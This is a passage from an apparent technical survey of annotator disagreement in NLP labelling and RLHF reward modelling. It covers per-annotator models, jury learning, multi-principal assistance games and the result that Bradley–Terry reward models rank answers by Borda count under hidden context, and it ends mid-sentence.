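Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, used "human label variation" as a more neutral term than "disagreement", which can suggest that someone is wrong even when several answers are plausible. Plank argues that this variation affects data collection, modelling and evaluation, so changing only the training target is not enough. The paper also provides a repository of public datasets with individual labels.

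Developers sometimes have good reason to want annotators to agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. A descriptive project might ask "Do you find this comment hateful?" and treat disagreement as part of the result. If a prescriptive project asks "Does this comment break rule 4?", disagreement may mean that the rule is unclear or that someone has misapplied it. They want dataset creators to choose one approach and document it, because otherwise later users can't tell which kind of disagreement they have.

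In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues reply that many projects combine the two. Annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". The project has to decide which answers to accept, and this is much harder for hate speech than for a painting of a bird.

### One output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. A language model called BERT turns a post into 768 numbers. Each annotator has a small layer, called a head, that turns those numbers into a probability that the annotator would call the post hateful. Most annotators have not seen most posts, so training uses only the labels that exist. Each label adjusts both the shared language model and the head of the annotator who gave it, so each head's predictions also improve with labels from other annotators.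 For a new post, every head makes a prediction and the system takes the majority.

Giving a model a separate output head for each annotator may help even if a developer only wants majority labels, because different annotators usually label different posts. If three tolerant people label one post and three strict people label another containing the same slur, the two majority labels may conflict even though all six annotators were consistent. A model with a single head is then trained on contradictory examples, while separate heads can learn each person's standard.

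The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 annotators and about three labels per post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared the heads with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, an ensemble of 18 separate models, and a "multi-label" model that had one output per annotator but no separately trained layers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful according to the labels) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags).

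| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label classifier | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Separate heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Using the heads improved the score on majority labels by about two points and added little training time. The gain came from fewer false positives. Precision rose from 49.5 to 59.0 per cent, but recall fell from 68.8 to 60.0. The test may also have slightly understated the model's performance, because a post's majority label comes from about three people, whereas the model takes a majority over 18 heads. The model can therefore be marked wrong when it correctly predicts what the larger group would have said.

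Results were less clear on Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 annotators. The heads beat the majority-label classifier on two emotions and did worse on four, but the ranges across repeated runs largely overlapped. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so the heads for those annotators had no positive examples of it. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four emotions, but the ranges still overlapped.

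The heads were more clearly useful for predicting disagreement. If 7 of 18 heads predict "hateful", the variance of the predictions is (7 × 11)/18², or about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, this variance tracked actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty, and did so for nearly all the emotions too. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it did not. A platform could therefore use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

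### Jury learning

Giving each annotator a separate head is practical for 18 people who have each labelled thousands of posts, but Gordon and colleagues had 17,280 annotators, most of whom had labelled only about 20 of the 107,620 social media comments. They borrowed a method from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film from their own ratings and those of similar people.

1. It represents the comment, the annotator and the groups she belongs to as lists of numbers. A neural network combines these to predict her toxicity rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
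2. The person deploying the system chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, with the seats split evenly between four racial groups.
3. The system repeatedly draws juries of real annotators who fit this description. It predicts each juror's rating and takes the average for each jury.
4. The median of these averages is the verdict. If three juries had averages of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, the verdict would be 1.1, which counts as toxic because it is at least 1.

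Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors. The make-up of the jury can also depend on the comment, for instance with more women for comments about women's issues. Another function finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict.

The system reports how many of the sampled juries reached each verdict, but this is not the share of people who hold each view. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group would call a comment toxic, and juries of twelve decide by simple majority. About 67 per cent of randomly drawn juries would vote "toxic", 16 per cent would vote "not toxic" and the rest would tie. Larger juries would vote "toxic" even more often, although the group's opinion had not changed.

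Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 5,000 new comments. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on aggregated labels. The standard classifier's error was much higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were similar (0.65 and 0.62). Jury learning also predicted the average rating of ten-person groups more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

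They then asked content moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time on the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37.2 per cent on the rest.

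It is hard to tell how many of the reversals came from the choice of jurors, because the two systems also use different models. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries drawn at random by the same system would have separated the two effects. A reversal also does not show that a decision improved, since jury learning assumes that people disagree about the right answer.

### Asking the group that a comment targets

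Jury learning requires someone to decide whose views matter. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein automated this choice for offensive comments, arguing that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge the harm. They used the same collection of comments as Gordon and colleagues.

Their system has two parts. The first takes a comment and generates a list of the groups it may harm. The second predicts how offensive a given annotator would find the comment. It uses a written description of the annotator, including her age, race, politics and religion, instead of an identification number. It also uses her answers to a short survey about which websites she uses, whether she has seen toxic posts and whether she thinks they are a problem. The system then finds annotators who belong to the targeted group and predicts their ratings. A platform could send a comment for review if the group's predicted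 rating differed from the majority's.

With both kinds of personal information, the error on individual ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error on the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The system also better predicted how much members of the targeted group disagree with each other, which is useful because treating a minority as unanimous would repeat the original problem within that group.

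The first part was less reliable. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and at least partly matched them 81 per cent. The figures for targeted groups may not fully reflect these mistakes, because the researchers describe testing the ratings of whichever group the system had picked.

### Can demographic traits predict a person's labels?

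Demographics might not predict individual judgments very well. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did not predict disagreement well on a hate speech task. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences by gender across several tasks. *Beyond Consensus* warns of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what individuals think from their group's average.

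Groups can differ widely in their judgments even when group membership predicts individual answers poorly. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another find a comment offensive. That difference may matter a great deal to a moderator, but a guess based on a person's group will be right only 60 per cent of the time. If the groups are the same size, a blind guess will be right 50 per cent of the time.

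The two studies of toxic comments used the same dataset, so they allow a partial test. The table gives the average error on individual ratings.

| Information added to the comment | Jury learning | Fleisig, Abebe and Klein |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographic traits | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographic traits and survey answers | – | 0.69 |
| Demographic traits and annotator's identity | 0.61 | 0.85 |

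In both studies, demographic traits reduced the error by 0.09. In jury learning, that was less than a third of the total improvement, and the rest came from learning about individual annotators. Adding annotators' identification numbers did not help Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, probably because their language model processed each number as text and could learn little from it.

Single traits were poor predictors. A model given only the annotator's race had an error of 0.88, the same as one given no personal information, and models given only gender, education or political leaning had errors of 1.0. The best single predictor was the annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, with an error of 0.87. Combining this opinion with race and social media use lowered the error to 0.79, as good as using the full set of demographic traits.

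Even the best result, 0.69, may come partly from recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct sets of survey and demographic answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers nearly identifies a person. This explanation is less likely for the three-question version, where each combination of answers covered 31 annotators on average.

Perspectivists had partly conceded the objection from the start. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* said that no demographic variable captures an individual's judgments. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models each annotator separately and shows where she stands within her group. It uses demographic traits mainly to choose the jury, so a platform can give women half the seats without assuming that women think alike.

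*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* adds that people from different backgrounds should have a say even if they often agree, and that a trait that doesn't matter across a whole dataset may matter for certain topics. These are good reasons to recruit a varied group of annotators, but they do not make demographic traits better predictors.

Researchers can also group annotators by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models built on clusters of annotators who tend to agree beat both majority-label models and models of each individual, and need fewer resources to train than the individual models. These clusters may still reflect demographics. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues describe a hate speech experiment in which grouping annotators by their labels helped to reveal their social backgrounds.

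### From individual annotators to distributions

A model of individual annotators can also produce a distribution for the whole group. If pₐ is the probability that annotator a calls a comment offensive, the predicted share of "offensive" labels is the average of pₐ over all annotators, written p̄. The variance of a randomly chosen annotator's answer then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₐ(1 − pₐ) + variance of pₐ

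The first part measures how much individuals waver, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. All three groups of ten in the table below would produce a soft label of about 0.6.

| Probability of answering "offensive" | Wavering within individuals | Differences between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Six people at 1.0, four at 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Six people at 0.8, four at 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
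| All ten at 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |

An ordinary soft-label model cannot tell these groups apart, but a model of individual annotators could if it had enough data about each person and a suitable design. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues convert each head's output to a yes or no before calculating the variance. For the group in the last row, all ten heads would predict "offensive" and the measured uncertainty would be zero, even though every annotator was unsure.

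The more labels each person has given, the easier it is to model her separately. Beyond Consensus, which covers more than 110 works, compares methods by how much information they share between annotators. At one extreme, a model learns each person's habits only from her own labels, as in the ensemble of 18 models. At the other, a model applies the same labelling rule to everyone. The survey finds that the most successful methods fall in between, sharing layers or representations but making some allowance for individuals. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a system that shares too much may make an unusual annotator look like everyone else.

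Some newer methods train on individual labels and the group's distribution at once. In simplified form, the loss described in the survey is

loss = errors on individual labels + λ × distance between actual and predicted distributions

where λ sets the importance of the second term and the distance may be a KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. One such model, DisCo (2023), predicts responses from individuals and combines them to estimate the distribution for a population. A 2025 method by Parappan and Henao adds demographic information, so that it can estimate how much people disagree within a subgroup. The survey finds few models of this kind so far.

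Like distributional reward models, models of individual annotators predict a spread of judgments. But they learn from labels linked to particular annotators, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the annotator's identity as hidden context.

### Deciding whose judgments count

Even with better predictions of who disagrees, someone must still decide what a system should do about the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* observes that most fairness tests in this field report differences between groups without specifying which differences would be unfair. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues similarly criticize researchers who collect many perspectives without making clear whether all should count equally. They recommend deciding this before collecting labels. For a medical question, only people with medical training may be suitable, while all members of a community should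 have a say in its rules.

The purpose of the labels can also change annotators' answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), who asked some annotators whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than to say that it had the relevant features. They seem to have considered the likely consequences, so descriptive labels may be too harsh for a system that punishes people.

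Keeping disagreement also makes quality control harder, because researchers can no longer treat unusual answers as a sign of carelessness. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including a few items with only one reasonable answer, or checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again.

Even if each user had a personalised model, developers would still have to decide where personalisation is appropriate. Fleisig and colleagues point out that such a model might support misinformation its user already believes.

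Some conflicts between annotators disappear when a system can produce more than a yes or no. Fleisig and colleagues imagine two annotators comparing a language model's answers, one who wants an answer that does not discriminate and one who wants a concise answer. They may disagree about which of two existing answers is better, yet a third could satisfy both. For conflicts that remain, Fleisig and colleagues suggest drawing on social choice theory. They note that, unlike an election, annotation can rarely include everyone affected, but that annotators can judge separate qualities of an answer, such as coherence and offensiveness, instead of casting one vote on the whole.

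## Disagreement in early RLHF and in multi-principal safety research, 2017 to 2022

While NLP researchers debated whether to keep annotators' disagreements, RLHF developers were collecting human judgments on a large scale, and their annotators disagreed too. The developers mostly saw this as a data quality problem, but they usually trained on each vote separately, which preserves more of the disagreement than a majority label does. In the same years, a few AI safety researchers began to study systems that must serve several people with different aims. This research is a second possible source for the idea of a distributional reward model.

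### Ties and errors in the first reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing the agents the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them.

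Each answer became a target distribution μ over the two clips. If the contractor preferred the first clip, μ was (1, 0), and if she thought them equally good, it was (0.5, 0.5). Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs that contractors could not compare. They applied the Bradley–Terry formula to each clip's total predicted reward, and the loss for a pair was

loss = −μ(1) log P(clip 1 preferred) − μ(2) log P(clip 2 preferred)

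This is the soft-label loss from NLP. The even split for a tie is a soft label, although it records one person's indifference rather than disagreement between people. The same format could have represented a 6–4 vote as (0.6, 0.4), but the database stored each judgment separately.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers clip 1, the adjusted probability is

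0.9p + 0.05

so it always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Under the plain formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as one clip gets much better than the other, whereas real people keep making them at a steady rate. The adjustment also limits the loss from any one vote to about 3.0 (−log 0.05), so a single odd answer can't distort the scores too much. However, it can also hide a small minority. If 5 per cent of people sincerely prefer the second clip, the model can explain all their votes as slips.

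Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the data and asked contractors to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They used this variation as a rough measure of uncertainty about the reward, which more data could reduce, and not as a measure of annotator disagreement. They trained the agent on the average of the models' predictions.

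On most Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as automatic answers based on the true score, or slightly worse. Often it only matched a set of automatic answers 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this may have been due to human error, inconsistency between contractors, or contractors working at an uneven pace. Treating inconsistency as a defect made sense here, because each game had a true score to recover.

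### Agreement between annotators of text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four texts. They noted that the task had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts were similar. Low agreement made it harder for them to check label quality.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by working more closely with their annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts. They gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the annotators agreed with them. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", so an annotator who disagreed with them was by definition less accurate.

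Ouyang and colleagues hired the contractors who trained InstructGPT partly for their agreement with researchers. They also hired a second group, without a screening test, to check whether people who had supplied no training data would like the model's answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not remove anyone for disagreeing.

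The table gives the published agreement rates. The last column converts them to kappa, assuming that two people who chose at random would agree half the time.

| Study | Whose judgments it compared | Agreement (per cent) | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators and researchers | 77 | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and other researchers | 73 | 0.46 |
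| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied training data | 72.6 | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied none | 77.3 | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers | about 63 | 0.26 |

The figures don't show a trend, because the tasks differ and each study compared different groups. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other no more often than the annotators agreed with the researchers. The researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the comparisons, even though they had designed the task together.

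An average agreement rate also doesn't show which comparisons annotators disagree on. A rate of 73 per cent could mean that they split about 84–16 on every comparison, or that they were unanimous on 46 per cent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. Telling these apart requires several votes on the same comparison, and Ouyang and colleagues collected only one for most of theirs, to save money. They acknowledged that more votes could show where annotators disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

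They tested whether their reward model depended on particular annotators. They divided the annotators at random into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent for the held-out group and 72.4 per cent for the training groups. The small gap suggests that the groups were similar, but random groups would be similar even if the annotators were deeply divided, since each would probably contain people from both sides.

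Whether low agreement is a problem depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators may apply the developers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or decide as representatives of the public how a system should behave. High agreement is a sensible goal in the first two roles, and the first fits Stiennon and colleagues' project well. Coyne considers agreement checks out of place when annotators are supposed to reflect a population's preferences, because a varied population should disagree.

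### What training on every vote keeps

As the earlier 6–4 example showed, a reward model trained on each vote separately fits the annotators' vote share, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model to every vote is already a form of soft-label training. This also holds for data with one vote per comparison, as long as developers assign comparisons to annotators at random. If 60 per cent of annotators would choose answer A over answer B, a randomly chosen annotator's vote has the same expected loss as a soft label of 0.6. The reward model has to learn that share from many similar comparisons without memorising individual votes, which would make it too certain. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they shuffled together all the comparisons from their annotators' rankings, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons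 for a prompt together.

The founding RLHF papers used a formula to turn comparisons into scores. Training with this formula on every vote also fitted the model's predictions to the vote shares, but the papers did not present this as a way to preserve disagreement.

The score difference does not show why annotators split. A 60–40 split in favour of A could arise because every annotator has the same weak preference and would choose A 60 per cent of the time, or because 60 per cent of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B.

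| | Shared weak preference | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two different annotators agree | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that one annotator gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |
| Fitted score difference | 0.41 | 0.41 |

A language model trained on these scores gets the same extra reward for producing A in both cases. In the first group, the choice hardly matters to anyone, but in the second, 40 per cent of people get the answer they always reject. The agreement rate is 52 per cent for both groups, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, and so would giving the reward model each annotator's camp as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues later proved that, when annotators differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's input, its scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

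In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group, whose members' preferences might deserve more weight. They also suggested models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. They did not propose predicting a distribution of scores, and their reward model, like Stiennon and colleagues', gave each answer a single score.

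### Several people, one assistant

AI safety researchers approached the same difficulty by starting with the people a system serves. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They grouped these by the number of people delegating tasks and the number of AI systems receiving them, and one group covers several people delegating to a single system. ARCHES is a research agenda and does not include a reward model.

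Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, gave the problem a mathematical form. An assistance game is a model in which a robot acts for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. Christiano and colleagues had described their own method as a special case, in which the person can only state preferences. With one person, the two sides share a goal, so the person has every reason to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues studied what happens when the robot acts for N people, each with a private reward function R₁, …, R_N. The robot tries to maximise

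R = W(R₁, …, R_N)

where W is a social welfare function, a rule for combining individual rewards. W might add the rewards up, or it might take the lowest, so that the robot helps whoever is worst off.

The robot infers each person's reward function by watching them perform a task, then combines the results and acts. Some inference methods return a probability distribution over the reward functions a person might have. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the robot can then choose whatever gives the highest expected welfare, averaging over this distribution before acting. The distribution therefore describes the robot's uncertainty about a person and does not predict how a group's judgments will vary.

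They were more concerned with dishonesty. Suppose a heating system learns from two people and adopts the average of the temperatures they choose. Anna wants 20 degrees and Ben chooses 24. If Anna honestly chooses 20, the room will be at 22, but if she chooses 16, she gets the 20 she wants. Fickinger and colleagues showed something similar in a simulated 5-by-6 grid, where a robot learned from the routes of two people who valued different features of the squares. The second person did best by being honest when their values were similar, but a misleading route served her better when they valued different features.

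Social choice theory suggests that no rule will remove the problem entirely. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard to cases where people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations. If a deterministic rule gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do, then either only two outcomes are possible or one person decides the outcome.

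Even when people choose honestly, their choices can fail to show a robot which option gives them the most total welfare. In a simpler game, people take turns choosing from a set of options, and the robot sees their choices but not how much they value each option. Suppose Anna values options A, B and C at 0.51, 0 and 0.49, and Ben values them at 0, 0.51 and 0.49. Anna always chooses A and Ben always chooses B, so neither ever chooses C, which would give them a total of 0.98 instead of 0.51. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for some sets of preferences, a robot that learns from such choices and then commits to an option loses welfare in proportion to the length of the game. With one honest person who always chooses her favourite, it loses none. They also designed a method in which the robot does not carry out an action a person has already chosen, which reveals more of that person's ranking.

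A second paper that December, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that a person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration against a common family of learning methods. Its practical example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

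The paper's remedy is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the people who make them. If Anna had to sit in a room at 16 degrees while the system learned, she would have less reason to exaggerate. When three people vote on three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter some reason to be dishonest. That share falls to a ninth if voters care as much about the direct effects of their own choices as about the result.

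This remedy transfers poorly to RLHF, because paid annotators don't bear the consequences of the answers they choose. They also have less reason to lie, since most won't be the model's main users. Misreporting is a greater risk when developers collect feedback from users, who may benefit from exaggerating. Soft labels and predicted distributions don't protect against this, because both use the votes as reported.

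### Predicting each participant's agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) combined reward modelling with social welfare functions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained a language model to write statements that a group could endorse. British participants in groups of four or five wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits.

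1. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 possible consensus statements.
2. A reward model took one participant's written opinion and one statement, and returned a score for how much that participant would agree. It repeated this for every participant and statement.
3. A welfare function combined the participants' scores for each statement, and the system chose the statement with the highest result.

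Bakker and colleagues trained a single reward model for all participants. The model took each person's opinion as input, which gave it part of the otherwise hidden context and let it score the same statement differently for different people. Participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings into pairwise comparisons, dropped the ties and trained the model to predict each person's choices. Opposite preferences from two participants did not conflict in the training data because each was paired with a different opinion.

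The welfare functions came from a single family:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is participant i's score and α sets how heavily inequality is penalised. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, at α = 1 a separate formula gives the geometric mean, and as α grows further the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose three participants would score one statement 6, 6 and 2, and another 4.5, 4.5 and 4. The first statement ranks higher by average score (4.67 against 4.33), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (4 against 2).

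In the main tests, which used the average, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a language model given only written instructions more than 70 per cent of the time. On questions that had divided a group, at least one statement won everyone's support in 40.8 per cent of rounds. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65 per cent of the time, though those opinions were not meant to find common ground.

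The statements reflected the group's particular views. When the system left out some participants' opinions, those participants rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did, but rated the writing quality about the same. Using the reward model to choose among 16 statements produced a smaller but statistically significant gain. Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the lowest rating in a group.

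Bakker and colleagues also had the data to separate inconsistency in one person's ratings from real disagreement between people, because participants rated every statement twice. They used the second ratings for quality control, removing 496 of the 1,524 participants in the training data for being too inconsistent.

A score for each participant comes closer to a distribution of judgments than one score for everybody. This approach resembles jury learning, the 2022 method that predicts individual annotators' ratings and combines them into a verdict. But Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model to rank statements for one person at a time, and used the scores to choose a single statement rather than to predict how opinions would be distributed. If the welfare function is an average, scores of 6, 6 and 2 count the same as three scores of 4.67.

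## The hidden context theorem and distributional preference learning, 2023

An ordinary reward model can learn the same scores whether annotators share a weak preference or split into two opposed camps. In December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when the model's input leaves out something that influenced the annotators, under certain conditions it ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. They also proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and tried it on chatbot data.

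### Adding hidden context to the formula

The standard theory gives each answer a utility u(a), a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) instead, where z is the hidden context. In a chatbot for college applicants, z might be a student's family income, which affects the answers she likes but which the reward model never receives. The share of comparisons in which people choose answer a over answer b is then

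p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ P(u(a, z) = u(b, z))

with z varying across the people and occasions that supplied the data. For any fixed z, the choice between two answers is certain unless they tie, so every other split in the votes comes from differences in z.

This definition covers several problems that researchers had studied separately. Annotators may have different preferences or follow different instructions. They may know something the model doesn't, such as the day of the week. They may also make random errors, in which case z includes an error for each answer. The reward model still has to give each answer one score, so its training must combine the utilities for all values of z.

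### The Borda count theorem

The Borda count of an answer is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over the other answers b

In an election, this amounts to giving a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below her. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a tie between each answer and itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

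Theorem 3.1 states that a Bradley–Terry reward model scores answer a above answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. If the hidden context z is the annotator's identity, a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons ranks the answers as a Borda election among the annotators would.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the model has the exact vote shares. It also assumes that researchers choose pairs of answers uniformly at random, and that the model can give each answer any score, regardless of the other scores. It allows for a small penalty on large scores. Without this penalty there may be no best fit, because if everyone prefers a to b, the loss keeps falling as a's score rises further above b's.

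The proof starts from the fact that, at the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Leaving out the penalty, this condition gives, for each answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where r is the fitted score, σ is the logistic function and the sums run over the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a if it meets every other answer once. The right side is the number it would actually get on average, which is its Borda count times the number of other answers. The fitted model therefore matches each answer's total wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

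The remaining step is to show that more wins mean a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short argument. Add half a win to both sides for the answer's tie with itself. The left side is now the same function for every answer,

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) over all answers c

evaluated at t = r(a). This function always rises with t, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The penalty adds another rising term and doesn't affect the argument.

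Most of this mathematics is much older than RLHF. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for total wins to Zermelo's work on tournaments. They say that the closest earlier version of the theorem is in a 2009 paper by Anderson and others, and that Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge similar results by Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), who did not consider hidden context.

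The 2023 paper added an account of where the conflicting votes come from. Earlier statements of the equation mostly assumed that the comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with one true strength for each competitor. Hidden context allows the votes to come from people who want different things. An and Du (2026) cite the result in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* as evidence that reward-model training can amount to a particular voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

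### An example with two camps

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the scores that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from their comparisons, with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
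| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Most annotators prefer A to either alternative, yet B gets the highest score. The model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but 60 per cent prefer A to B. B does well because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count gives higher scores to answers that many people find acceptable and lower scores to divisive ones. Critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

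The order of A and B also depends on C. If nobody had compared C with the others, A would score 0.41 points higher than B. But with four nearly identical versions of C, B's Borda count rises to 0.88, while A's stays at 0.6. This matters because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

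In this example, keeping the minority's votes puts the minority's favourite first, but taking majority labels before training would put A first. A would win both of its contests, B one and C none, so the reward model would rank them A, B, C. In general, fitting Bradley–Terry to majority labels ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. The choice between majority labels and individual votes therefore also affects which voting rule the developer applies. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote before training.

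A developer can also postpone the choice by training a classifier to predict the vote share for each pair and applying a voting rule afterwards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest in an appendix. Pairwise shares are enough for the Borda count or the Copeland rule, but not for rules that assign points by rank differently from Borda, because two sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise shares but different winners under those rules.

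Voters in a Borda election also have a reason to lie. Suppose the 60 per cent who like A best pretend to rank the answers A, C, B. B's Borda count falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Social choice theorists already knew of this weakness, and Fickinger and colleagues had found similar incentives in multi-principal assistance games. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators could influence a reward model in the same way.

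Real training data seldom meets the theorem's conditions. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, the model would put A first, as most annotators do. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives its own proof of the theorem and cautions that the result may fail when some pairs appear more often than others. Limits on how a model can assign scores can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and others that a model whose scores are a linear function of fixed features may rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The Borda count is therefore a guide to what reward models tend to learn and may not describe any one of them exactly.

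### When votes and average utility disagree

Many developers would like a reward model to rank answers by average utility, written ū(a), which reflects how much each person gains or loses. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover this average. When annotators compare answers instead, the result depends on how the hidden context affects their votes.

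Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth +10 to the 20 per cent of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80 per cent, who find it a minor nuisance. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of mentioning the grant is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = +1.2

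but only 20 per cent of users prefer the answer that mentions it. The reward model therefore learns a score difference of

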